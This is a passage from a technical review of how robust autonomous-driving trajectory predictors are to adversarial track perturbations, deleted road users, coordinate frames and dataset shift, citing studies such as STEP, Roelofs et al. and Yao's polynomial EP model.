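They also recommend maps, because an attack on the past path does not change the map. On nuScenes, a map makes Trajectron++ more accurate both with and without an attack, and gives it the lowest error under attack. However, the attack raises its error by 4.12 metres with a map, compared with 3.42 metres without one.

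Attacks also transfer between models, though they are less effective. Of the changed paths that the team built against one model and tested on another, 90% raised the second model's error. But an attack built against GRIP++ produced only 15.5% as much error on Trajectron++ as on GRIP++, averaged over six error measures.

### Keeping the attacked path drivable

Position limits were too weak to keep attacks realistic. In *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models*, Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) attacked Trajectron++ on the L-GAP dataset, which contains left turns driven by 16 people in a simulator. With a position limit of 0.9 metres, the average error over all predicted paths (ADE) rose from 0.115 to 4.045 metres. The changed tracks had an average acceleration of 53 metres per second squared, more than five times gravity, and turns with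 a radius of about 5 centimetres. The 2022 method did little better, at 49 metres per second squared. The team puts this down partly to the dataset, which contains several collisions that raise any limit based on its range of accelerations.

Their own method changes how the car is driven instead of where it is. It works out the acceleration $a_t$ and the curvature $\kappa_t$ (how sharply the car turns) at each step of the recorded path, alters them, and then rebuilds the path from the start:

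$$v_{t+1} = v_t + a_t\,\Delta t, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + v_t\,\kappa_t\,\Delta t, \qquad p_{t+1} = p_t + v_{t+1}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\theta_{t+1}\\ \sin\theta_{t+1}\end{pmatrix}\Delta t .$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $\theta$ the heading and $p$ the position. The attack may alter the acceleration by at most 2 metres per second squared and the curvature by at most 0.05 per metre. A penalty of $-\ln(d_{\max} - d_t)$ keeps the displacement $d_t$ below the limit $d_{\max}$, because it grows without bound as $d_t$ approaches $d_{\max}$. Braking 2 metres per second squared harder for one second puts a car 1 metre further back, so even a 1-metre limit allows the strongest change in acceleration for only about a second.

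The method also constrains the car's future path. If a driver is about to turn left, the attack might shift the past path so far that the car can no longer make the turn. A forecast of "straight on" would then be right for the changed car, but it would count as an error because the recorded driver turned. The attack therefore changes the future path too, and keeps it close to the recorded one. With this constraint, the ADE of Trajectron++ rose only to 0.250 metres, compared with 1.030 metres without it.

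Schumann and colleagues conclude that much of the damage attacks did in earlier studies probably came more from inputs far outside the training data and beyond what a vehicle can do than from a failure of the model. A model that fails under an unrealistic attack may therefore not be fragile on real roads.

Some attacks also barely change distance errors. The same team built one that steers a car into the self-driving car while keeping the forecast close to the harmless original. About 72% of the changed futures contained a collision with the self-driving car, but only about 2% of the forecasts did. The ADE was 0.123 metres, almost the same as with no attack.

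### Four predictors on German roundabouts

STEP, the September 2025 benchmarking framework from much the same group, uses this attack to compare newer models. It was still under review in April 2026, according to the publication list in Mészáros's dissertation, *Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction for Urban Driving* (2026).

STEP trained three versions each of ADAPT, FJMP, AutoBot and Wayformer: one only on Argoverse 2, one only on rounD, and one on Argoverse 2 and then on a small part of rounD. The rounD stage of the third version used a twentieth of the training rounds and a lower learning rate. STEP tested all twelve networks on rounD scenes in which a car entering a roundabout can either yield or go first.

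It then built attacks against the rounD-trained versions of ADAPT, AutoBot and Wayformer, with displacement limits of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 metre, and tested every network on the changed tracks. FJMP's data preparation blocks the gradient calculation, so FJMP was tested only on attacks built against the others. The table gives minADE in metres under the attacks built against ADAPT.

| Model | Training data | No attack | 0.25 m | 0.5 m | 1 m |
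|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | Argoverse 2 | 3.059 | 3.237 | 3.402 | 3.606 |
| ADAPT | Both | 1.817 | 1.922 | 2.097 | 2.357 |
| ADAPT | rounD | 1.735 | 1.821 | 1.991 | 2.319 |
| FJMP | Argoverse 2 | 5.813 | 6.588 | 6.731 | 6.881 |
| FJMP | Both | 2.608 | 12.077 | 12.047 | 12.029 |
| FJMP | rounD | 2.022 | 12.598 | 12.579 | 12.519 |
| AutoBot | Argoverse 2 | 5.004 | 9.317 | 9.381 | 9.445 |
| AutoBot | Both | 1.876 | 12.276 | 12.285 | 12.287 |
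| AutoBot | rounD | 1.646 | 14.478 | 14.477 | 14.494 |
| Wayformer | Argoverse 2 | 3.211 | 8.271 | 8.432 | 8.528 |
| Wayformer | Both | 1.272 | 9.357 | 9.457 | 9.613 |
| Wayformer | rounD | 1.359 | 10.206 | 10.238 | 10.309 |

The column without an attack shows the effect of distribution shift alone. Every model did much worse when moved from American streets to German roundabouts, but brief training on rounD recovered most of the loss. Wayformer did slightly better with this extra training than when trained on rounD alone (1.272 metres against 1.359). The shift mostly affected the positions the models predicted for the cars. All four Argoverse-trained models could still tell drivers who went first from drivers who yielded, scoring 0.966 to 0.984 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

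FJMP and ADAPT were trained on the same recordings and have similar errors on ordinary Argoverse 2 scenes, at 0.772 and 0.730 metres. On rounD, FJMP's error is 5.813 metres and ADAPT's is 3.059 metres. Neither the training data nor accuracy on ordinary scenes explains that gap. It could come from the model, the way it was trained, or chance, which cannot be ruled out because STEP reports only one value for each combination.

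Attacks widen the gaps between models. The 1-metre attack raised the error of the rounD-trained ADAPT by 34%, while AutoBot's became almost nine times as large and Wayformer's more than seven times as large. Training on Argoverse reduced the damage for FJMP, AutoBot and Wayformer, which the STEP team attributes to the dataset's greater size and diversity. The team also considers ADAPT's architecture inherently more robust, because the model withstood the attacks regardless of which dataset it was trained on.

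### Separating the model from the data

A two-by-two comparison shows how much each factor contributes. It uses the minADE of ADAPT and Wayformer under the 1-metre attack built against ADAPT.

| | Trained on rounD | Trained on Argoverse 2 | Effect of switching to Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 2.319 m | 3.606 m | +1.287 m |
| Wayformer | 10.309 m | 8.528 m | −1.781 m |
| Effect of switching to Wayformer | +7.990 m | +4.922 m | |

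Switching the model changes the error by 4.9 to 8.0 metres, while switching the training data changes it by only 1.3 to 1.8 metres. Argoverse training made ADAPT less accurate under attack and Wayformer more accurate, so the average effect of the data over the two models is close to zero.

ADAPT's penalty for training on Argoverse 2 instead of rounD has little to do with the attack. Even without an attack, the switch raised its error by 1.324 metres, because the training data came from a different country. If we subtract each network's error without an attack, ADAPT's degradation is practically the same after rounD training (0.58 metres) and Argoverse training (0.55 metres). Wayformer's falls from 8.95 to 5.32 metres, so on this measure Argoverse training helps only Wayformer.

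It is harder to say why Argoverse training helps Wayformer. The Argoverse-trained models began with much larger errors, so they had less accuracy to lose. Under attack, the error of the Argoverse-trained FJMP rose by only 1.07 metres, but it reached 6.88 metres. The comparison also swaps one whole dataset for another, so it cannot show whether size or diversity made the difference.

The attacks may also have been weaker against the Argoverse-trained networks because the team built them against the rounD-trained ones. The 1-metre attack built against the rounD-trained ADAPT raised that network's error by 0.58 metres, while those built against AutoBot and Wayformer raised it by only 0.06 and 0.09 metres. But an attack seems to lose little of its effect when only the training data differ, since the one built against the rounD-trained ADAPT did almost as much damage to the Argoverse-trained ADAPT.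 A fair test would require a new attack built against each of the twelve networks.

The networks that trained on both datasets are the strongest evidence against the size-and-diversity reading. They had learned from all of Argoverse 2 and from some rounD scenes as well, so if size and variety protected a model, they should have degraded about as little as the networks with Argoverse 2 alone. They did not. For the 1-metre attack, the degradation in metres was:

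| Model | Argoverse 2 | Both | rounD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| FJMP | 1.07 | 9.42 | 10.50 |
| AutoBot | 4.44 | 10.41 | 12.85 |
| Wayformer | 5.32 | 8.34 | 8.95 |

Brief training on rounD removed most of the apparent benefit of Argoverse 2 for three of the four models. Those models may have become fragile by fitting fine details of the rounD recordings, which the attack then disturbed. The extra training also made the networks more like the ones the attacks were built against, and it may have overwritten some of what they had learned from Argoverse 2. STEP cannot distinguish between these explanations, but none of them requires a large and varied dataset to be protective in itself.

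### Errors that hardly depend on the attack

The error of the rounD-trained AutoBot and Wayformer barely changed from one attack to another. This is unexpected, because an attack should do more damage when it may move the path further, and most damage to the model it was built against, as happens with ADAPT. AutoBot's error stayed between 14.474 and 14.494 metres under nine attacks, built against three different models with three different limits, despite a fourfold increase in the permitted displacement. Wayformer's error stayed between 10.160 and 10.309 metres, and at the 1-metre limit the attack built against ADAPT hurt it slightly more than the one built against Wayformer itself.

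One possible reason is that these models are so brittle that even the smallest attack breaks them completely. Another, which the STEP paper does not consider for these models, is that much of the error comes from the processing rather than the attack. To build a changed track, the method converts the recorded positions into accelerations and curvatures and back, and the paper says that it also smooths the tracks to keep these values reasonable. All nine attacks share this processing, so a model that depends on the exact form of the recorded tracks would fail by about the same amount under each of them. The STEP paper suggests that smoothing may explain why ADAPT sometimes had a lower error under an attack than without one (1.620 metres against 1.735).

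Smoothing alone is known to increase prediction error. When Zhang and colleagues smoothed every test track as a defence, error on ordinary scenes rose by 28% because the models had been trained on unsmoothed tracks. The ninefold increase in AutoBot's error was much larger, but Zhang and colleagues used different smoothing and different models.

A follow-up from the same group, *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a direct test. They attacked ADAPT and Trajectron++ on rounD and on the simulated left turns of L-GAP. Because L-GAP is small, they also trained the models for it on nuScenes. The table gives the ADE in metres without a defence. The setup differs from STEP's, so only comparisons within the table are meaningful.

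| Model | Dataset | No attack | 0.25 m | 0.5 m | 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | rounD | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.654 | 0.747 |
| Trajectron++ | rounD | 0.116 | 4.989 | 5.562 | 6.335 |
| ADAPT | L-GAP | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.262 | 2.952 |
| Trajectron++ | L-GAP | 0.473 | 0.663 | 0.844 | 2.057 |

The defence, randomized smoothing, adds random noise to the input 20 times, runs the model on each noisy copy and averages the forecasts. One version adds the noise to the accelerations and curvatures, so every track goes through the same kind of conversion as in an attack. This version was also tested on scenes with no attack, which shows the effect of conversion and mild noise alone. On rounD, at the lowest noise level, ADAPT's error fell from 0.537 to 0.494 metres, while Trajectron++'s rose from 0.116 to 0.533 metres.

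This fits the idea that ADAPT, unlike other models, tolerates reprocessed tracks. But conversion and noise added about 0.4 metres to the error of Trajectron++, while the smallest attack added 4.9 metres, so at least for that model, the attack itself seems to cause most of the increase, not the processing. This study did not include AutoBot or Wayformer.

The missing control would take little work. A team would run the undisturbed rounD tracks through the same conversion and smoothing, with the attack set to zero, and give the result to all twelve networks. If AutoBot's error jumped to around 14 metres, its figures in STEP would be almost no evidence about adversarial robustness. If the error stayed near 1.6 metres, AutoBot would really be as brittle as those figures suggest. Until someone runs this control, it is well established only that ADAPT and the other models respond differently to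 altered tracks of some kind.

### What in ADAPT might matter

Model size is an unlikely explanation. Aydemir and colleagues report 1.4 million parameters for ADAPT and 1.5 million for AutoBot, yet among the networks trained on rounD, ADAPT's error rose the least and AutoBot's the most. The STEP team concludes that large models are especially vulnerable, but the most affected model in its results is one of the smallest, at least in its published form.

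*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses a different, weaker argument to rule out capacity. It compares a plain neural network, a transformer and a model based on inverse reinforcement learning (which infers drivers' goals from their behaviour) on the same intersection data. All three had very low errors without an attack but differed under one, and the paper concludes that neither a shortage of data nor capacity explains the difference. But low errors on ordinary scenes only show that each model had enough data and capacity for those scenes, and staying accurate under attack may take more of both.

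Several parts of ADAPT's design could make it tolerant of altered tracks. For example, it summarizes each road user's past by keeping only the largest value of each feature over time, and then compares road users with one another. AutoBot instead applies attention across the individual time steps. A small change at one moment may therefore be less likely to spread through ADAPT.

ADAPT also forecasts in a fixed order, proposing an end point for each possible path, correcting it, and only then filling in the positions between the car and the end point. During training, errors in the filled-in path do not alter the part of the network that chooses the end point. This may keep small irregularities in the past track from distorting the whole forecast, although nobody has tested it under attack.

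Aydemir and colleagues emphasise ADAPT's adaptive head, which proposes the end points using weights that adjust to each road user. Besides the summary, the head receives the road user's last two positions and current heading. Zhang's team credited FQA's robustness to its reliance on the last two positions. The attack in STEP may be weakest at those positions because, as Schumann and Hagenus's team noticed, its limits on the future path also restrict how far it can move the end of the past path. If ADAPT relies heavily on the last two positions, the attack would make it look more robust than it is, but this is a guess that STEP did not test.

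Aydemir and colleagues tested their model's robustness on INTERACTION, a dataset of busy junctions and roundabouts. When they added random noise averaging up to 2.56 metres to the input coordinates, minADE rose only from 0.161 to 0.169 metres. They present this as evidence for the adaptive head, but they didn't run the same test on a version without it. On clean data, the adaptive head clearly improved accuracy, cutting minADE from 0.244 to 0.161 metres. Random noise is also a much milder test than an attack, because its errors tend to cancel over a whole track.

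The robustness might not come from the architecture at all. For the original Argoverse dataset, Aydemir and colleagues trained ADAPT on scenes randomly enlarged or shrunk by up to 25%, with some road users deleted at random. Training on distorted scenes may well help a model cope with distorted tracks. The follow-up study found a large effect of this kind for Trajectron++ on rounD. When the team also added noise during training and kept the defence on during testing, the error under the 1-metre attack fell from 6.335 to 1.104 metres with the same network design and the same recordings. However, the error without an attack rose from 0.116 to 0.376 metres.

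ADAPT's advantage also depends on the dataset. On rounD, the half-metre attack raised ADAPT's error by 0.12 metres and Trajectron++'s by 5.45 metres. On L-GAP, the same attack raised ADAPT's error by 1.09 metres (93%) and Trajectron++'s by 0.37 metres (78%). If ADAPT's architecture alone made it robust, it should have kept its lead on L-GAP. Something about the simulated left turns in L-GAP, or about training on L-GAP and nuScenes together, removed the advantage that ADAPT had on the German roundabouts in rounD.

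## Different models trained on the same data

The most direct way to test whether robustness comes from architecture is to train several models on the same recordings. Researchers usually attribute any difference in robustness between these models to their architectures.

Models trained on the same data still differ in more than their architecture. Some have ten times as many parameters as others. Developers tune their own model carefully but often run competing models with the settings from the original papers. Some networks learn to forecast one vehicle per scene, while others learn to forecast every road user in it. Comparing complete models can show that some are more robust, but not which of these differences is responsible. To find out, researchers run an ablation study, in which they compare two versions of one model that differ in a single part. Hagenus and colleagues recommend ablations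 to learn how a model's components affect its robustness.

### Deleting the road users who don't matter

Later studies mostly build on the comparison that Roelofs and colleagues released in 2022 and published at a robotics conference in 2024. The researchers deleted irrelevant road users from Waymo test scenes. To identify them, five annotators watched each 20-second recording and marked every car, cyclist or pedestrian whose presence would change how a human drives the recording vehicle. Because deleting a relevant road user would spoil the test, the annotators were told to include doubtful cases, and a road user counted as relevant if even one annotator marked it. Of the relevant road users, 24% were marked by only one annotator.

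The labellers did not mark road users that influenced the recording vehicle only indirectly. In a queue of five cars, for example, they marked only the car directly ahead, although the first car's braking would eventually affect the recording vehicle. A few of the deleted road users may therefore have mattered a little.

The team trained MultiPath++, Wayformer and SceneTransformer on the original Waymo training scenes. It then deleted road users from the test scenes in four ways and scored only the forecast for the recording vehicle. The table covers three of these deletions and omits the fourth, which removed only stationary road users. The relative change is Abs(Δ) divided by the original minADE.

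| Model | Trained to forecast | Original minADE | Abs(Δ), all irrelevant deleted | Relative change, all irrelevant deleted | Relative change, as many irrelevant deleted as there are relevant | Relative change, all relevant deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | Recording vehicle | 0.376 m | 0.141 m | 37.5% | 16.4% | 40.6% |
| SceneTransformer | Recording vehicle | 0.250 m | 0.067 m | 26.8% | 9.3% | 27.1% |
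| Wayformer | Recording vehicle | 0.393 m | 0.101 m | 25.7% | 10.6% | 31.1% |
| MultiPath++ | Everyone | 0.900 m | 0.226 m | 25.1% | 11.5% | 25.7% |
| SceneTransformer, separate forecasts | Everyone | 0.305 m | 0.081 m | 26.6% | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| SceneTransformer, joint forecasts | Everyone | 0.493 m | 0.170 m | 34.5% | 10.3% | 42.0% |

Removing irrelevant road users changed every model's error, by 25.1% to 37.5%. The size of the change has no clear link to accuracy, since the error of the most accurate model (0.250 metres) changed by 26.8% and that of the least accurate (0.900 metres) by 25.1%. Four of the six models are within two percentage points of each other, and the study doesn't report variation between training runs, so their order means little. Only the MultiPath++ trained to forecast just the recording vehicle and the joint SceneTransformer stand apart from this group.

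Other teams have since reused the labels, including Navarro and colleagues (2026) for the background split of ControlledShifts. *Curb Your Attention* (Ahmadi, Mercurius et al., 2024) added MTR, whose relative change was 21.5% when trained on the recording vehicle alone, lower than that of any model in the original table. When MTR was trained on a wider set of road users and a fifth of the Waymo data, the change was 19.5%. *Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso et al., 2026) also trained MTR on a fifth of the data and reported 12.7%. These last two results, for nominally the same model, differ by almost seven points, probably because of training recipes or scoring, and that gap is wider than the one between most of the different architectures above.

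### One architecture, first and last

Changing only the training target moved MultiPath++ from the bottom of the ranking to the top. The table includes two versions with the same architecture, trained on the same recordings. The version trained to forecast only the recording vehicle has the highest relative change, and the version trained to forecast all road users has the lowest.

Training on everyone did not make the forecasts steadier, though. The average change rose from 0.141 to 0.226 metres, and the ratio fell because the ordinary error rose faster, from 0.376 to 0.900 metres. Measured in metres, the version trained on everyone is the least robust model in the table. For SceneTransformer with separate forecasts, the same switch barely changed the ratio (26.8% and 26.6%), so the effect of the training target also depends on the model.

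A low percentage can also mean that a model makes little use of other traffic. This may be why Wayformer's predicted paths moved least, whether or not the deleted road users mattered. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that a model with no attention to other road users would score as 100% robust on this test, even though it would be unsuitable for a car.

Dividing a model's response in the table to losing all relevant road users by its response to losing the same number of irrelevant ones gives a rough measure of how well it tells the two groups apart. The ratio is 2.2 for the MultiPath++ trained on everyone, 2.5 for the other MultiPath++, 2.9 for Wayformer, and between 2.9 and 4.1 for the three SceneTransformers. The MultiPath++ trained on everyone therefore does worst by this measure, although it has the lowest relative change. Distance accounts for part of every ratio, because relevant road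 users are 28 metres away on average, compared with 49 metres for road users in general.

### Coordinate frames

The coordinate frame in which a model describes positions might affect its robustness. An agent-centred model shifts and rotates the scene to put the target at the origin, and repeats this for every target. A model with a global frame describes all road users once, usually relative to the recording vehicle. This is faster, but *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios* (2025) notes that it tends to be less accurate for road users far from that vehicle. Query-centred models such as QCNet store each road user and lane in its own frame and describe the relative placement of each pair. They encode the scene only once, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of road users, and *DRoPE* (2025) notes that most such models save memory by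 using only close neighbours.

MultiPath++ and Wayformer use agent-centred frames, while SceneTransformer uses a global frame. Roelofs and colleagues found that SceneTransformer tended to be more sensitive than Wayformer when the deleted road users were all far away, and suggest that large coordinate values in the global frame may be the reason. But the two agent-centred models differ by 12 points in the table, while SceneTransformer is within about a point of Wayformer. The choice of frame alone cannot explain this pattern, and the three models differ in many other ways.

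Cui, Casas and colleagues (2022), in *GoRela*, isolated the frame with an ablation. Their model describes a pair of elements $i$ and $j$, with positions $c$ and heading directions $h$, by three quantities:

- the distance $\lVert c_i - c_j \rVert$,
- the angle between the headings $h_i$ and $h_j$,
- the angle between $h_j$ and the line that joins the two elements.

Rotating or moving the whole scene does not change this encoding. Replacing it with positions in a shared global frame raised brier-minFDE by 30%, from 1.45 to 1.89 metres, when both versions were trained on a quarter of Argoverse 2.

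That result concerns ordinary accuracy. To test robustness, the team rotated test scenes around the recording vehicle, imitating rare situations such as a U-turn, when the car isn't aligned with its lane. GoRela's error stayed almost constant at every angle, while the errors of four older models, including SceneTransformer, varied much more. The encoding also reduced the need for data. With 20,000 training scenes, GoRela beat the older models trained on about ten times as many, and a version without the encoding did clearly worse. A suitable frame of reference can apparently replace many recordings, because the network doesn't have to learn from examples that a left turn is the same manoeuvre whether the car starts facing north or east.

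This encoding protects the model only against changes in the information it omits. It still relies on headings, so a wrong heading for the target would distort the target's relation to everything else in the scene, much as it did for MultiPath++.

### Forecasting everyone together

SceneTransformer allows a cleaner comparison than the coordinate frames do, because Roelofs and colleagues trained the same network on all road users in the same recordings in two ways. One version forecasts each road user independently, while the joint version produces six futures that each cover the whole scene. The relative change is 34.5% for the joint version and 26.6% for the independent one, which led the team to suspect that joint models attend too much to irrelevant traffic.

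The other columns of the table don't fit this suspicion well. When the team deleted a small number of irrelevant road users, equal to the number of relevant ones, the two versions were close, at 10.3% for the joint version and 8.2% for the other. The gap was widest when the team deleted the relevant road users, at 42.0% against 29.7%. The joint version reacts more strongly to all road users, especially the relevant ones, which is roughly what one would hope for from a model of interaction.

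Jost and colleagues provide some evidence on the other side. They estimated how much each neighbour helps a forecast, using a measure from game theory called the Shapley value. To do this, they added the neighbours to the scene in many random orders and averaged the change in error when each one joined. Keeping only the neighbours that helped cut minADE by 8% for BeTop, a joint model (from 0.988 to 0.912 metres), but by only 1% for MTR, which forecasts each road user separately (from 0.700 to 0.695 metres). So unhelpful neighbours seem to harm the joint model's forecasts more. But BeTop was trained on all of Waymo and MTR on a fifth of it, and the MTR figure covers only scenes with at most 24 road users, which have fewer neighbours that could harm the forecast.

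### Parked cars and missing turns

Roelofs and colleagues suggest two more causes after inspecting the worst failures by eye. In one scene, after the deletion, some of MultiPath++'s predicted paths turned right in the middle of a straight road. The team suspects the model had learned to infer where cars can drive from the vehicles parked along the kerb, even though it had a detailed map of the road.

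Deleting only stationary road users changed the models' errors by 14% to 25%. But some stationary vehicles matter to the driver, and the deletion doesn't show what the model used them for. MultiPath++ does use its map to some extent, because its error rose in the heading benchmark when the map was missing. If parked cars serve as a backup for the map, deleting both should increase error much more than the separate deletions suggest. Roelofs and colleagues did not run that test.

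The remaining suggested explanation is that the models may differ in how they spread their six paths. MultiPath++ and SceneTransformer learn from the data which movements to cover, so they can use several paths for different speeds in the same direction and leave some possible turns uncovered. In one example, SceneTransformer forecast a right turn correctly but missed it entirely once the irrelevant road users were removed. MTR refines its paths from a list of candidate goals. Its lower relative change (21.5%) would fit this explanation, but it differs from the other models in many other ways.

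### Limiting the influence of other traffic

If models rely too much on irrelevant neighbours, one remedy is to restrict what they can learn from neighbours. Ahmadi and colleagues added a small network to an MTR-style model to predict, for each pair of road users, whether one influences the other. The main network then suppresses information from neighbours predicted to have no influence, and a training penalty keeps the number of predicted influences low.

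In an ablation with everything else fixed, this part lowered the relative change from 23.6% to 15.7%, and an additional training task lowered it to 15.4%. This is good evidence that a single component can change sensitivity. Accuracy got slightly worse, with minADE rising from 0.385 to 0.395 metres.

The headline claim that the model is up to 54% more robust than the next best needs more caution. It refers to a version that keeps only 4% of the possible links and has a relative change of 9.9%, against MTR's 21.5%. MTR is still more accurate after the deletion, with a minADE of 0.360 metres against that version's 0.399. Comparing changes in error also exaggerates the new model's advantage when both models are tested at unfamiliar locations in the INTERACTION dataset. The new model's average error rises by 0.20 metres and MTR's by 0.28, a reported 29% improvement. Most of that difference comes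 from the new model's worse starting point (0.19 metres against 0.14), and the errors at the new locations are 0.39 and 0.42 metres.

Jost and colleagues tested a related module, a conditional information bottleneck, in five existing models. It comes after the part of the network that encodes the neighbours, and training penalizes it for passing on information that does not help forecast the target. They trained four of the models five times each, with and without the module, which few studies in this field do. The table gives the relative change in minADE, with the standard deviation across runs, for the two models they tested by deletion.

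| Model | Irrelevant deleted | Relevant deleted |
|---|---|---|
| MTR | 12.7% ± 1.7 | 61.7% ± 6.3 |
| MTR with bottleneck | 11.6% ± 0.3 | 58.1% ± 1.0 |
| EDA | 17.0% ± 0.4 | 72.7% ± 1.5 |
| EDA with bottleneck | 14.8% ± 0.7 | 65.6% ± 4.7 |

The gain for MTR is within the variation between runs. EDA's gain is clearer, but its response to relevant road users fell by a similar proportion, so the module mostly reduced its reaction to traffic in general. Jost and colleagues agree that the module doesn't teach models to tell relevant neighbours from irrelevant ones. It also made MTR, EDA and QEANet slightly more accurate but LAformer and the joint BeTop less accurate on most measures, so its value depends on the rest of the architecture. The team chose the strength of the penalty by searching over many values, which gave the modified models some extra tuning.

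Their results from repeated training are the hardest to reconcile with the architecture explanation. They compared five copies of QEANet, trained on the same data from different random starts, and counted how many copies each neighbour helped. The copies agreed hardly more often than chance would predict. A single trained copy gave consistent results when they ran it repeatedly, so the disagreement arose during training. The neighbours a network relies on therefore depend heavily on its random start, even when the architecture and data are fixed.

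### Coordinates that follow the road

The strongest case for an architectural remedy comes from changing how a model describes the road. *Improving the Generalizability of Trajectory Prediction Models with Frenét-Based Domain Normalization* (Ye, Zhou and Wang, 2023) replaces ordinary map coordinates with road-aligned Frenet coordinates. The method picks the lane centreline that best matches the vehicle's past track in position and shape, then describes each point by its distance $s$ along that line and its sideways offset $d$ from it. A car that keeps to its lane through a sharp bend then has nearly the same coordinates as one on a straight road.

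They sorted about 245,000 scenes from the original Argoverse dataset into ten groups by features such as lane shape, then trained five models on seven of the groups and held out the other three for testing. Next, they retrained all five models with road-aligned coordinates and changed nothing else. The table gives minADE in metres for familiar and unfamiliar groups.

| Model | Ordinary coordinates, familiar → unfamiliar | Rise | Road-aligned, familiar → unfamiliar | Rise |
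|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour with map | 0.634 → 1.969 | 210% | 0.828 → 0.998 | 21% |
| LSTM (recurrent network) with map | 2.087 → 2.262 | 8.4% | 2.092 → 2.106 | 0.7% |
| WIMP | 0.751 → 0.831 | 10.7% | 0.760 → 0.772 | 1.6% |
| LaneGCN | 0.715 → 0.765 | 7.0% | 0.722 → 0.733 | 1.6% |
| HiVT | 0.764 → 0.860 | 12.5% | 0.776 → 0.788 | 1.6% |

With ordinary coordinates, LaneGCN is the most robust of the three strong models (WIMP, LaneGCN and HiVT), which Ye and colleagues attribute to its use of the relative positions of centrelines. With road-aligned coordinates, all three degrade by 1.6%, so the choice of coordinates seems to account for most of the difference in robustness between them. Road-aligned coordinates also reduce all five models' error on unfamiliar roads, so the improvement in robustness isn't just an artefact of higher error on familiar roads. The three strong models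 do have about 1% more error on familiar roads with these coordinates.

The test strongly favours this method, however, because the team defined unfamiliar scenes largely by lane shape, which road-aligned coordinates remove. A gain on new road shapes is weak evidence of robustness to new driving habits, sensor faults or weather. The method also depends on choosing the right centreline, and Abouelazm, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* that tying each forecast to one lane makes lane changes hard to model.

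Their alternative restricts the model's predictions to the road. An algorithm uses the map to find the left and right edges of the road in every direction the car may legally go. The network then predicts a path as a weighted mix of the two edges, so the path has to lie between them, and a final layer turns the path into movement a real car could perform. They added this to HPTR, a transformer that already encodes positions relative to one another, and trained it on Argoverse 2. Ordinary minADE rose slightly, from 0.88 to 0.95 metres.

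They then bent the roads in 100 test scenes into artificial curves and ripples. On these roads, 66% of the original HPTR's predicted paths left the road, compared with 1% of the new version's. The original did poorly even though its relative encoding should keep the viewing direction from affecting its forecasts. The new version's output layer nearly guarantees that paths stay on the road, so its result shows that the constraint works but doesn't measure how accurate the forecasts were on the bent roads.

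Left U-turns, which were absent from the training scenes, are a better test of accuracy. The constraint cut minADE on these turns from 7.42 to 3.11 metres, but neither version predicted a path that ended within 2 metres of where the car went.

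## Trajectory format and augmentation, tested between two datasets

Besides keeping predicted paths on the road, another way to build an assumption into a model is to restrict the shape of every track and lane it handles. Yue Yao and several co-authors introduced such a model in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations* (2024), where they trained models on Argoverse 2 and tested them on Waymo. In January 2025, Yao and colleagues trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2. Yao's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, extended both experiments.

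### Points and polynomials

Most predictors receive a past track as a list of points, one per reading, and output the future path in the same form. Five seconds at ten readings a second gives 50 points, or 100 numbers. A polynomial describes the same track as a smooth curve with far fewer numbers. Yao's model, EP (short for "Everything Polynomial"), uses Bernstein polynomials, in which a few control points pull the curve into shape:

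$$c(\tau) = \sum_{n=0}^{N} \binom{N}{n} (1-\tau)^{N-n}\,\tau^{n}\, w_n, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1 .$$

Here $c(\tau)$ is the position after a fraction $\tau$ of the time has passed, $N$ is the degree of the polynomial, and $w_0$ to $w_N$ are the control points. For example, a curve of degree 2 could have control points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (10, 10) metres. Halfway through the time, their weights are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so the car is at (7.5, 2.5), in the middle of a left turn.

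EP describes five seconds of past movement with a degree-5 curve, which takes six control points, or 12 numbers. It uses degree 6 for six seconds of future movement and degree 3 for each piece of lane. The network predicts the car's position, velocity and acceleration three and six seconds ahead. These values and the current position determine all seven control points of the future path, so every forecast starts where the observed track ends.

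The curve also filters out measurement noise, which matters because small errors in a track can become large errors in a forecast. The thesis estimates that one component of the noise in Argoverse 2 vehicle positions is about 4.4 centimetres. If a model worked out a car's speed from only the last two readings, a tenth of a second apart, independent errors of that size would typically make the speed wrong by 0.6 metres per second, and a straight-line forecast 4.1 seconds ahead wrong by about 2.6 metres. Real models don't depend on two positions, since both datasets also supply velocity estimates.

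A curve of degree 5 can't follow this jitter. Along either axis it can reverse direction at most four times, while 50 noisy readings can do so dozens of times, so fitting the curve averages the errors. If the errors are independent, an ordinary least-squares fit of six control points to 50 readings leaves about $\sqrt{6/50}$, or 35%, of the noise. EP uses a Kalman filter, which updates the control points with each new reading, but it smooths the track for the same reason.

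The restriction also limits what a network can learn about one dataset's format. Argoverse 2 stores a straight lane as two end points, whereas Waymo stores a row of points along it. A network that reads the points as stored receives different inputs for the same kind of road and may come to depend on the format. EP receives four control points per piece of lane from either dataset.

### The cost in accuracy

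A polynomial can only approximate the motion of a car that waits at a red light and then pulls away, because a polynomial that is constant for any stretch of time is constant throughout. To find out how much this matters, Yao's thesis work included fitting curves to recorded tracks, after discarding those that looked like sensor failures, such as cars accelerating faster than 6 metres per second squared. Over eight seconds, the curves missed the recorded positions of Waymo vehicles by an average of 3.7 centimetres along the direction of travel and 1.6 centimetres across it. On Argoverse 2, the figures were 9.3 and 3.3 centimetres. The curves missed a few of the remaining tracks by more than a metre, which Yao attributes to tracking errors that the filtering didn't catch.

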